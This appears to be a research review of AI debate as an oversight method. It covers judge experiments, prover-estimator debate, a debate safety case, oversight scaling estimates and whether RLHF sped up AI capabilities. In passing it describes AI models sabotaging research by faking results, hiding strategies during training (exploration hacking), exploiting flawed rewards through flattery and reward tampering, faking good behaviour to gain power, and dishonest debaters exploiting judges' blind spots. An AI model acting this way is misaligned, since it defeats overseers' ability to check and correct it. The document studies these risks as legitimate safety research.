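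| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. The researchers regard this as the safer estimate, so they put the gains at 7 to 16 points.

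Where debate helped, the researchers found that the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other cases, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had written instead of testing it. The difference in ability between debater and judge doesn't explain these results, because it was almost the same for the larger Qwen models as for the gpt-oss models, and only the Qwen judge benefited.

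The judge improved mostly by rejecting more wrong solutions. With debate, it accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about the same share of the right ones. In training, accepting a wrong solution is usually the worse error because it rewards flawed work.

The whole gain came from the critic's opening statement. When the researchers removed all later speeches from the successful pairings, the judges reached the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time. A developer who only wants a verdict could therefore ask for one criticism and skip the rest of the debate. The researchers don't extend this conclusion to training, and in Google DeepMind's training runs an extra reply helped when the judge was weak.

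The explanation is still a hypothesis because the experiment covered only five pairings. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so we can't tell from the experiment which matters more. The experiment also involved no training.

In the successful pairings, judges who read the critic's statement scored within three points of the critic itself, so debate in effect passed the critic's ability on to the judge. This limits what the gains mean for safety. The critics in this experiment had no reward for misleading anyone, but a critic trained to win might have one. The researchers recommend checking whether the critic is better than the judge before anyone relies on debate, but developers would struggle to do this on hard-to-check tasks because they would have no answer key.

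Very weak judges may do better when models collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step. For the weakest judge, this was 6.3 points better than debate on average, but for two stronger judges it was 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. The researchers suggest that a weak judge finds it easier to verify an agreement than to judge between sophisticated opponents. Collaboration might therefore help where oversight is most difficult, but it could also reward the two systems for agreeing on a lie. Irving and colleagues designed debate as a contest to remove that incentive.

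### People and AI models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested whether debate can overcome what a judge already believes. Its questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also think that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market. The researchers chose participants so that about half held the right general belief and half the wrong one.

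Participants picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among people who instead questioned a single consultant, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after).

The 507 people in the experiments were split across five conditions. The percentages for the main debate condition are consistent with a group of 92, of whom 38 were right beforehand and 53 afterwards. This group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so part of its improvement could have come from people guessing again. The consultancy group had less room to improve this way. The result is encouraging but needs repeating with a larger group.

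A supervisor could get more from such debates by considering how confident people are and by combining their verdicts. Among people who were at least 85 per cent confident after reading a debate, 75 per cent were right, compared with 61 per cent of all participants in the same analysis. When the researchers grouped people's verdicts and weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 46 per cent before the debate to 65 per cent after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve the results further.

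The results for AI judges were less consistent:

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise in accuracy for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. Two other small models also became less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with consultancy, which lowered its accuracy from 84 to 77 per cent.

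These figures don't show that people are inherently better at judging debates. The relevant facts were probably in the AI judges' training data, so most of them began with high accuracy and could gain little. When the researchers prompted the models to hold general beliefs, half of which were false, accuracy started near 50 per cent and debate raised it by ten points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven for GPT-4o. Debate didn't help Claude Sonnet 4. When told to hold false beliefs, Claude was right 13 per cent of the time before the debate and 8 per cent after it. The researchers note that their prompt told judges both to stay in character and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, so some of the models may have been staying in character.

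Using several AI judges didn't reliably solve the problem. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent, because judges in the minority gave in whether or not they were right. Discussion did help when the seven judges were a mix of models with different assigned backgrounds, raising accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent.

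On balance, this evidence supports using debate to help people oversee models more than using it to automate training. Reinforcement learning requires verdicts on far more outputs than people could read, so developers turn to AI judges. People could still use debates to audit a sample of a model's work or to decide a few important questions. Debate can also improve training when the AI judge is only moderately reliable, as it did in DeepMind's mathematics experiments. But developers can't assume that debate will help an AI judge just because it helped a person.

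### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

These experiments used ordinary prompted models or amateur human debaters. The theory of debate is about debaters that have learned to play as well as possible, and most of it concerns how much computing power an honest debater needs. If refuting a lie takes far more computation than constructing it, the dishonest debater will usually win.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate. It is called doubly efficient because the honest debater's work grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and the judge does much less still. A dishonest debater gains no advantage even from exponentially more computing power. Roughly, the honest debater writes out a long calculation, the opponent disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. This requires an honest debater that can write out its reasoning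 in steps, but Buhl and colleagues point out that an AI system may know some things only through rules of thumb learned from many examples, as an experienced doctor may recognise an illness without being able to explain how.

Even an argument in clear steps can go wrong if the debaters can't tell which step is false, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates it with an example from Barnes. Suppose Alice claims that 91 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, so she only has to rule out 2 to 9. She makes four claims: that neither 2 nor 3 is a factor, neither 4 nor 5, neither 6 nor 7, and neither 8 nor 9. Bob knows that 91 is 7 × 13, so he disputes the claim about 6 and 7 and wins.

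Now suppose that the number has 600 digits and is the product of two large primes. Bob can use a fast test to learn that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them on an ordinary computer. Alice divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims that each range contains no actual factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these claims is false, but not which one. If the rules require him to name it, he will lose 999 times out of a thousand.

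If the judge instead ruled against any long argument that hadn't been checked in full, honest debaters would lose on questions whose correct answers require long arguments. Supervisors need the most help with those questions.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still divides her case into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. In the example, he can put every claim at 99.9 per cent. His estimates then imply that about one of the thousand claims is false, which is what he believes. Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong, and she can't, because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

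The example also shows a drawback of this solution. If Bob had put every claim at 100 per cent instead of 99.9, the conclusion would have changed from "not prime" to "prime". An argument that such small errors can overturn is unstable, and according to Buhl and colleagues, the protocol gives no answer to questions that rest on unstable arguments. This is safe but unhelpful, and nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. It is also unclear how often obfuscated arguments would come up in practice, because most experiments have used short debates on questions with short answers.

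All of these protocols rely on the judge's final decision. Random mistakes by the judge tend to cancel out over a long training run, but systematic ones don't. Debaters also have a lot of control over which question the judge decides. If a judge is right about 99 per cent of small questions, a dishonest debater with 300 ways to develop an argument may find about three that end in a question the judge gets wrong, and it only needs one. The judge's average accuracy would then be a poor guide to how often the debater could win with a lie.

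Voudouris and colleagues analysed this danger in 2026 and showed that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They suggested juries of varied judges as a possible remedy. The experiments with AI panels give that remedy some support, since discussion helped varied panels. But when most of a uniform panel shared a false belief, voting preserved it.

### A safety case with missing evidence

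A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a system won't cause serious harm where people plan to use it. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate. Its example is an AI system, slightly more capable than people, that does AI research inside the company that built it. One copy answers researchers' questions. Another spends about twelve hours running experiments in a data centre with no outside connection, does one or two weeks' worth of human work in that time and delivers a paper. The company then resets the data centre. The risk is that the system could sabotage the research, for instance by faking results.

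The argument has four main premises. The first is that training has taught the system to play the debate game close to optimally. The second is that optimal players give correct answers in all but a small share of cases. The third is that the share of wrong answers stays small while the company uses the system. The fourth is that a small share of wrong answers can't cause a disaster in this setting. The table divides the first two into parts.

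| Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Near-optimal debaters can exist with realistic computing power | Partial: theory exists, but it is unclear whether both debaters in prover-estimator debate can be efficient |
| Training will find them | Weak: efficient methods exist for much simpler games |
| The model won't avoid good strategies during training | None: no reliable way to check |
| A single debate gives the same answer as an exhaustive one | Partial: proofs for stable arguments only |
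| Real questions are stable enough | None |
| An exhaustive debate before human judges would reach the truth | Partial: theoretical arguments and small trials such as those of Michael and colleagues |
| An AI model can imitate the human judges accurately | None for this purpose, but testable |
| The error rate stays low in use | A straightforward argument, as long as training continues |
| The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | Plausible for a sealed data centre, not yet shown for a real system |

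Buhl and colleagues say that having no check on what the model avoids during training is a major gap. Training can only reward strategies that the model tries. A model could hide a counterargument from people by never using it, and would then seem to have finished learning. This is called exploration hacking. One idea for detecting it is to stop training one debater and keep training the other against it. If the first debater were playing as well as possible, its reward shouldn't fall much.

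The sketch needs the premise about exhaustive debates because nobody can check the system's answers directly. It compares a debate with an imaginary process that considers every possible argument and counterargument and has human judges decide each line. People could trust a single debate if it reliably produced the same answer as this process and the process reliably found the truth. But the process could fail if, for example, a debater used a word in one sense in one part of an argument and in another sense elsewhere, since a judge who sees only one part wouldn't notice. The researchers expect getting good enough judgements from people to be among the hardest parts of the case.

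Human judges would be too slow for training, so an AI model would have to imitate their verdicts. The encouraging results with people would carry over to training only if the model imitated those verdicts well.

The last premise depends on how many bad actions the agent can take. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 10,000 actions before the next reset and one in a thousand is bad, so about ten are bad. If sabotage that gets past the checks would take a hundred bad actions, the company is probably safe. This reasoning fails if bad actions can build up across resets, or if a single action could do great harm, as it could in many uses of a very capable system.

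Buhl and colleagues say the argument isn't strong with current techniques. Experiments on judges address only one of its requirements, that the verdicts used to reward the model are mostly right.

### More capable debaters

Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than earlier studies had reported. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to estimate how far such a trend might go.

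Engels and colleagues used four games in which one model oversees another, and gave each model an Elo rating for each role. In the debate game, the judge was the overseer. They compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. More capable models were better judges of debates about common misconceptions, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. They find this promising because it suggests that a good overseer can stay effective against very persuasive systems.

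They also point out that the flat result for debaters is expected because the two sides of a debate improve together. But if debaters know more and more while a given judge's accuracy stays the same, debate closes a shrinking share of the gap between the debaters and the judge.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points above its overseer, a lead that corresponds to winning 91 per cent of the time. Their estimate was 51.7 per cent for debate and 9 to 14 per cent for the other games, which involved secret identities, hidden flaws in programs and an AI trying to escape. But the debate result is barely above chance, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half of the time, whereas random play almost never succeeds in the other games.

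It already allows for oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so ten steps that each work 95 per cent of the time would all work only about 60 per cent of the time. The estimates are rough because they come from extending lines fitted to prompted models in simple debates. They may be too optimistic, because nobody had trained these debaters to exploit the judge, or too pessimistic, because nobody had trained the judges either.

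Some researchers who support work on debate doubt it will ever scale to arbitrarily powerful systems. They would use it on systems of roughly human or somewhat higher ability, where it could make AI-assisted safety research more trustworthy. Others think some form of debate might scale much further, but only with substantial new ideas. The safety case sketch is close to the doubters' position in practice, since it assumes a system that is not extremely superhuman. If the doubters are right, the alignment benefit of debate depends on what people do with the extra time it gives them.

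### From accurate verdicts to honest goals

Experiments so far have shown that debate can make verdicts more accurate under certain conditions. More accurate verdicts could plausibly also give the models trained on them better motives. Kenton and colleagues cite research in which models that had learned simple ways of exploiting a faulty reward, such as flattery, went on to tamper with the reward itself. A judge that rewards fewer false or flattering answers gives a model fewer chances to learn such habits, and may make the model less likely to fake good behavior in training to gain power later.

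A model that values honesty and a model that has only learned that the critic will catch its lies can write exactly the same answers. Even a perfectly accurate judge would reward both equally. The two would behave differently only when the second model expected a lie to go undetected.

Buhl and colleagues' safety case avoids this problem by defining honesty as giving correct answers and assuming that any remaining errors are as harmful as a hostile system could make them. They hope that a model with a provably low error rate would in practice usually have the same goals as its developers, but they list the step from honest answers to aligned actions as an open problem. To test that step, researchers would have to compare debate-trained models with otherwise similar ones in situations where deception would benefit them and no critic is checking their behavior. None of the experiments on judges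 made this comparison.

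## Have earlier oversight methods made AI systems more capable?

RLHF has made AI systems more capable. Safety researchers at OpenAI brought it to language models, partly as groundwork for debate, and it became a standard step in turning those models into products. The record is less clear for methods that resemble debate more closely. For each method, it matters whether capabilities researchers cited or reused the safety research, how much they gained from it, and whether the idea also arose independently. If it did, the safety research probably made less difference.

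### How RLHF got from safety research into products

Training agents on people's reactions predates the safety work. In 2009, Knox and Stone published TAMER, a system in which a person watched an agent and rewarded or punished it as it acted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues made a related approach work with deep neural networks in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. Their simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons of its behavior, which took a person less than an hour to make.

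They did this work for the sake of safety. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical, so they took little interest in the deeper problems he expected such training to have. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would start on those problems. Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017, planning to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate. His team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and some of its members later began putting RLHF into production.

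Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT, which was the same size as GPT-3, in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3 was given a prompt that helped it follow instructions. The additional training took less than 2 per cent of the computation that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

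So capability work reused the safety research directly, and some people did both. The gain in usefulness was also very large for its cost. But the gain seems to have come more from drawing out abilities GPT-3 already had than from adding new ones. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it might respond to a question with a list of similar questions even when it was able to answer. RLHF also made the model worse on several standard tests of reading and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, and reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data into the RLHF training.

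The comparison with GPT-3 also doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because InstructGPT first learned to imitate the contractors' answers. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), better separates RLHF from imitation. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model about ten times as large that had only learned by imitation, the figure was 43 per cent. At least on this task, adding RLHF to imitation improved the results a lot.

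### Did RLHF speed up AI?

Christiano published his defence of RLHF in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He responded to the objection that RLHF makes AI systems more profitable and so brings dangerous capabilities closer. He argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' income at the time, because imitation worked nearly as well and other quick fixes could remove the most obvious problems. He also expected safety research to cause only a small part of the progress in capabilities, since few people do it and they aren't trying to speed up that progress.

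A critic in the comments found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT, which the critic thought differed little from GPT-3 except for RLHF. The critic estimated that ChatGPT alone had added about $10 billion to AI investment by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

Christiano gave other reasons for ChatGPT's success. The model behind it was much stronger than the original GPT-3, it had learned to hold a conversation, and anyone could use it easily. He added that most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become and would have found out soon anyway. He thought OpenAI could have achieved nearly the same effect by training the model to imitate good conversations.

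Both sides looked for evidence by comparing pairs of models. OpenAI offered developers text-davinci-002, which was tuned by supervised learning, and text-davinci-003, which was tuned with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. A developer who used these models most days had noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, and a much less obvious one from there to text-davinci-003. But text-davinci-002 also had a newer base model than the original GPT-3, so the big improvement can't all be due to tuning.

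The critic then pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which threatened and insulted some of its users in February 2023. The critic argued that if Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, as an outsider had guessed, then RLHF had made the difference between a product that a company could sell and one that it couldn't. Christiano thought that Microsoft had just trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Another commenter noted that average scores on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to how a model will behave when people try to make it misbehave. That is a fair criticism of the comparison between the two davinci models, since a company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a great deal about its worst answers.

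The gap between the two sides narrowed once they expressed it in terms of time. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was happy to accept an increase of that size.

| What sped up AI | Who estimated it | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
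| 2–5% more investment in AI | Christiano | 1–2 weeks, or less than a week if the increase lasts one year |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | The critic | 8–16 weeks |

The critic's figure is higher partly because the extra money might go more directly into building very powerful AI than most investment does, and partly because of a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race. The critic also worried that more companies would enter the field and make it harder to regulate. Both sides made clear that their numbers are guesses. The numbers estimate *c*, the speed-up in dangerous capabilities. Neither side estimated *a*, the speed-up in oversight, so we can't tell from the exchange whether the net effect was good or bad.

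### Would somebody else have developed RLHF?

Christiano was confident that companies would have adopted RLHF eventually. He thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without the safety researchers. In his view, developing it before it mattered commercially gave those researchers an early start on whatever came next.

The critic replied that Schulman was partly motivated by safety and might have avoided RLHF if persuaded that it was removing an obstacle to commercial use. The critic added that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. The critic also recalled that in earlier conversations, supporters of RLHF, including Christiano, had thought it unlikely to have a large commercial effect, because otherwise people who cared more about capabilities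 would already have been working on it.

Earlier research on learning from human feedback supports Christiano's claim that RLHF would have arrived anyway, but not his claim about when. DeepMind, which the critic didn't mention, trained a chatbot called Sparrow with RLHF in 2022, but it had also taken part in the 2017 work, so the method had apparently not spread far beyond the groups that developed it. This counts against the argument that a safety method can't be commercially important if other companies are ignoring it.

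Christiano was more convinced by the criticism that safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and worked on methods that suited smaller models. Most of the work meant to follow RLHF didn't succeed with models as strong as GPT-3, and began to succeed only with later ones. He had expected debate and related methods to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but he was wrong by "about 2 orders of magnitude". RLHF therefore sped up products before it did much for debate. He also thought the best case for a negative effect was about safety researchers helping to train language models at all, rather than about RLHF in particular.

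### Did RLHF help with safety?

Christiano gave several reasons to think that it did. Researchers can study a method's failures better once they have built it, and they will struggle to convince others of a speculative problem while ordinary ones remain unsolved. Debate also trains a model on the verdicts of an expensive judge, so it needs the same training setup. These benefits are real if debate or a similar method eventually works, because someone would have had to build that setup first.

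Other objections would reduce the safety benefit without changing the speed-up:

| Objection | Christiano's reply |
|---|---|
| RLHF hides problems, so nobody fixes their causes. | Researchers can still train models without it, and it helps them produce realistic examples of models misleading their overseers. Without it, developers would hide the problems in cruder ways. |
| RLHF is less safe than imitation at the same level of usefulness. | Probably false, though he is uncertain. If RLHF has special risks, people will avoid them by understanding it, not by hoping that nobody uses it. |
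| Slower progress would give safety research more time. | People would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would later be more abrupt. Most useful safety work will happen close to the time of danger. |
| Training on human evaluations can never work for very capable systems. | This would be a powerful argument if true, because most of the benefits would disappear. But he doesn't find the case for it convincing. |

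Another commenter preferred models that only predict text, because their output reflects the world that the text came from. RLHF changes those predictions, and the commenter thought that a change meant to make a model more polite might have unforeseeable side effects. Christiano replied that nearly all the changes people complained about also appear after supervised training, and asked for a clear account of how they would lead to catastrophe. The commenter agreed that supervised training has the same problem, but expected companies to use RLHF on a much larger scale.

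The last objection in the table, which matters most for the comparison with debate, is a disagreement about p, the probability that the method still works on superhuman systems. Christiano claimed only that debate was plausible for mildly superhuman systems. He also didn't think research on RLHF was automatically good, and wanted researchers to show that each project addressed an important failure.

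### Critiques written by models

OpenAI's work on critique models used the criticism in debate without the contest between debaters. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to point out flaws in summaries by imitating human critiques. People found about 50 per cent more flaws with the models' help. In summaries written to mislead, people found the intended flaw 45 per cent of the time with help, compared with 27 per cent without it.

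The same paper reports that large models could use their own critiques to improve their summaries, which is a capability gain. It also compares how well a model could write an answer, recognise a flawed one and explain the flaw. The results suggested that even large models recognise flaws that they don't put into words. Getting models to explain more of these flaws would help supervisors to learn what a model can recognise, but it would also give the model better criticism to learn from.

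McAleese and colleagues turned to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They had people insert bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug, then used RLHF to train a model called CriticGPT to find such bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. It found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless. It also reported errors that didn't exist, though people working with it did so less often than the model alone.

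OpenAI announced that it was starting to use models like CriticGPT in labelling its training data. After RLHF, this is the clearest case of reuse, because corrected labels make the next ChatGPT's supervision more accurate and also teach it to program better. But OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of products trained with and without such critics, so nobody outside the company knows how large the gain is. The idea of having a second reader check code is also obvious, since software companies routinely make programmers review each other's work. The safety research probably contributed more by showing how to train such a reviewer.

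### Prover-verifier games

Prover-verifier games are the method in this group most similar to debate, since they train a strong model against a weaker checker. Anil and colleagues proposed them in 2021, and Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI adapted them for language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). They trained strong models to write solutions that weak models could verify, and found that this also made the solutions easier for people to check.

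In the game, a prover solves school mathematics problems and a verifier estimates whether each solution is right. The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* reports that the prover was a stronger model from the GPT-4 family and the verifier a much weaker one. The prover alternated between a helpful role, in which it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" role, in which it was rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. Between rounds, the researchers used the answer key to train the verifier on both kinds of solution. The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover became more accurate and easier to follow.

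A model rewarded only for correct answers became more accurate than the helpful prover, but its solutions were harder to read. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging them as they did judging less optimised solutions. The researchers called the loss of accuracy in the prover-verifier game a "legibility tax". A capabilities team with an answer key would therefore have done better on these problems without the game, just as it would have done better without debate in Kenton and colleagues' comparison of debate with RLVR.

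That makes prover-verifier games a poor example of spillover, unless developers use them on problems without an answer key. The verifier in this experiment needed an answer key for training. A verifier that learned from checkable problems and then reliably judged other work would be much more valuable, and press reports in 2025 suggested that OpenAI had something like this.

### The "universal verifier"

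According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, OpenAI was increasingly relying on reinforcement learning with a "universal verifier", which automatically rates a model's responses even on subjective tasks such as creative writing. The article attributes its account of GPT-5's development to a report by The Information. It also reports that OpenAI used the verifier in the model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and that OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek had suggested this reinforcement learning system could become the basis for artificial general intelligence.

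If this verifier came from the prover-verifier research, safety work would have contributed to one of the most important capability advances of that year. But the article doesn't mention prover-verifier games. The evidence for a link is that both projects used the word "verifier" and came from the same company. An ordinary AI judge with more computing power and better sources than the model it grades would fit the article's description just as well. The blog post *How Confident Are You, ChatGPT?* also doubts that a universal verifier was the key to the Olympiad result, and suggests that the model's ability to estimate its own uncertainty mattered more.

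It is therefore reasonable to believe that OpenAI used some general-purpose AI judge in training. That it owed anything to safety research is speculation.

### DeepSeek's proof checker

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published much more about its own method. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) starts from two weaknesses of RLVR in mathematics. A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a proof has no final answer for a program to check.

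DeepSeek had experts grade proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and predict its grade. The verifier could earn full reward by correctly predicting a low grade while inventing the faults, so DeepSeek trained a meta-verifier to check whether the faults were real. DeepSeek then used the verifier's grades to train a model that writes proofs. This model also had to assess its own proofs, and received more reward when its assessment was accurate. As the proofs became harder to grade, DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each one and used the combined results as new training data for the verifier.

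The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. With a lot of computation for each problem, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, where the best human score was 90. DeepSeek started from a strong model, so these results don't show how much the verifier contributed, but they do show that training a generator against a learned critic can be part of a very capable system.

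DeepSeek's design, in which one critic checks another, looks like the debate-like scheme that Li and colleagues had in mind. An important difference from debate is that the verifier is rewarded for agreeing with experts and has no opponent to beat. DeepSeek says it chose the design to meet the needs of mathematics, and a team that wanted better proofs could have arrived at it without reading about oversight. The case is therefore stronger evidence that capability researchers want reliable critics than that they got them from safety researchers.

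### Multi-agent debate

Multi-agent debate shares its name with the safety proposal but has no weaker judge. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues had several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. Debate raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 77 per cent for a single model to 85 per cent. They cited Irving and colleagues' proposal as similar earlier work, explaining that people make the final judgement in it. They also drew independently on the idea of the mind as a society of simpler parts, which Marvin Minsky made famous in the 1980s.

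The gain was smaller than it looked. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues compared debate with a majority vote among independent answers, using the same number of responses. They used GPT-3.5 and the same kind of school problems:

| Number of responses | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
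| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

In this test, a single response was right 76.7 per cent of the time. Debate improved on that, but asking the model more often and taking the most common answer improved on it more, so the discussion itself added nothing beyond the benefit of collecting more answers.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, explain why this can happen. They treat each model as having a degree of belief p in the right answer, which it updates after reading the others. If the others are on average as likely to be right as it is, reading their answers doesn't change its expected belief. A model improves only if its own criticism of what it has read favours the right answer more than its previous belief did. They call the size of this effect δ:

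expected new belief = p + δ ÷ (S + C)

S is the weight of the evidence the model already has, and C is the weight added in a round. Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 10 and the model gives the right answer a probability p of 0.6. In one round, five answers add a weight of 1 each and the model's own criticism adds 5, so C is 10. If 4 of the criticism's 5 units go to the right answer, instead of the 3 expected from p alone, δ is 1. p then rises by 1 ÷ 20, to 0.65. In the next round S is 20, so the same advantage adds only 1 ÷ 30.

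Models that read the same discussion also start to make the same mistakes, which makes voting less useful. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, N models whose answers have correlation ρ are worth N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth fewer than two independent ones. This would explain why such debates often improve at first and then stall or get worse.

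Liu and colleagues then trained models to criticise better. A model wrote eight solutions to each mathematics problem. The researchers chose two of them and asked the model to consider both and answer again. In one version, the two solutions always had different answers. In both rounds, the researchers rewarded answers that matched an answer key. The models, which had three to eight billion parameters, became better at debating in groups and at solving problems alone. But the second round added four or eight responses per problem, so the extra computation in training might explain some of the gain.

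This method is the closest that capabilities research has come to debate training, but it lacks a judge, which is the part that matters for oversight. The reward comes from an answer key instead, so the method is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It builds on the work that began with Du and colleagues. Any influence from the safety proposal was probably indirect and small.

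### Debate in AI research assistants

Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025), uses debate on tasks that no program can check. A scientist describes a research goal, and several agents based on Gemini 2.0 propose hypotheses, review and rank them, and combine the best ones. Some hypotheses come from simulated debates between experts. The hypotheses compete in pairs in a tournament with Elo ratings, where the system compares the most promising ones by simulating a scientific debate about them. Researchers tested a few of its proposals in the laboratory, including existing drugs that might work against a form of leukaemia.

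The co-scientist would be a striking case of spillover if its debates came from safety research. Google describes them as a form of self-play and a way to get better hypotheses from more computation, both familiar ideas from game-playing AI. The debates don't train the model or help a weaker judge supervise it, although the scientists using the system still decide what to test. The word "debate" is too common to establish a connection to safety research. Showing one would require evidence that the designers used results from oversight research, such as a particular protocol or a way to stop the judge from favouring long arguments.

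Safety research has also borrowed from capabilities research. The 2018 debate proposal took self-play from systems like AlphaZero, and InstructGPT used a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm that Schulman and colleagues had published in 2017. Two methods that both have models play against themselves may each derive from earlier work on Go or chess, so someone who credits debate research with every similar method will overestimate its influence.

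### How far is RLHF a fair precedent?

RLHF is a fair precedent for how spillover can happen. Researchers solved a supervision problem, the solution made models much more useful, and colleagues at the same company put it into a product. Conditions are similar for debate, since Google DeepMind both studies it and sells access to its models. A few years without commercial use are not very reassuring, because five years passed between the first paper on deep RLHF and ChatGPT, and useful results from training debaters are only about two years old.

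RLHF's history is a more limited guide to the size of the effect. RLHF gave companies a way to make a text predictor do what people ask, which they had badly lacked. InstructGPT, which was trained with it, won 85 per cent of comparisons with GPT-3 for a small fraction of GPT-3's training cost. A developer who considers debate today already has RLHF, RLAIF and RLVR, and would gain only what debate adds to them. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, that gain was about two percentage points at its peak, and it required extra computation and a more complicated training run.

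People also remember RLHF because it succeeded. Iterated amplification, another method that Christiano hoped to reach through RLHF, breaks a hard question into easier ones that people can answer with AI help, and it has had no comparable commercial success. We would expect much less spillover from debate if we judged by the average oversight method instead of by RLHF. Even the methods that most resemble debate have had mixed results. OpenAI uses critics, but prover-verifier games lowered accuracy, and one form of multi-agent debate did worse than a majority vote.

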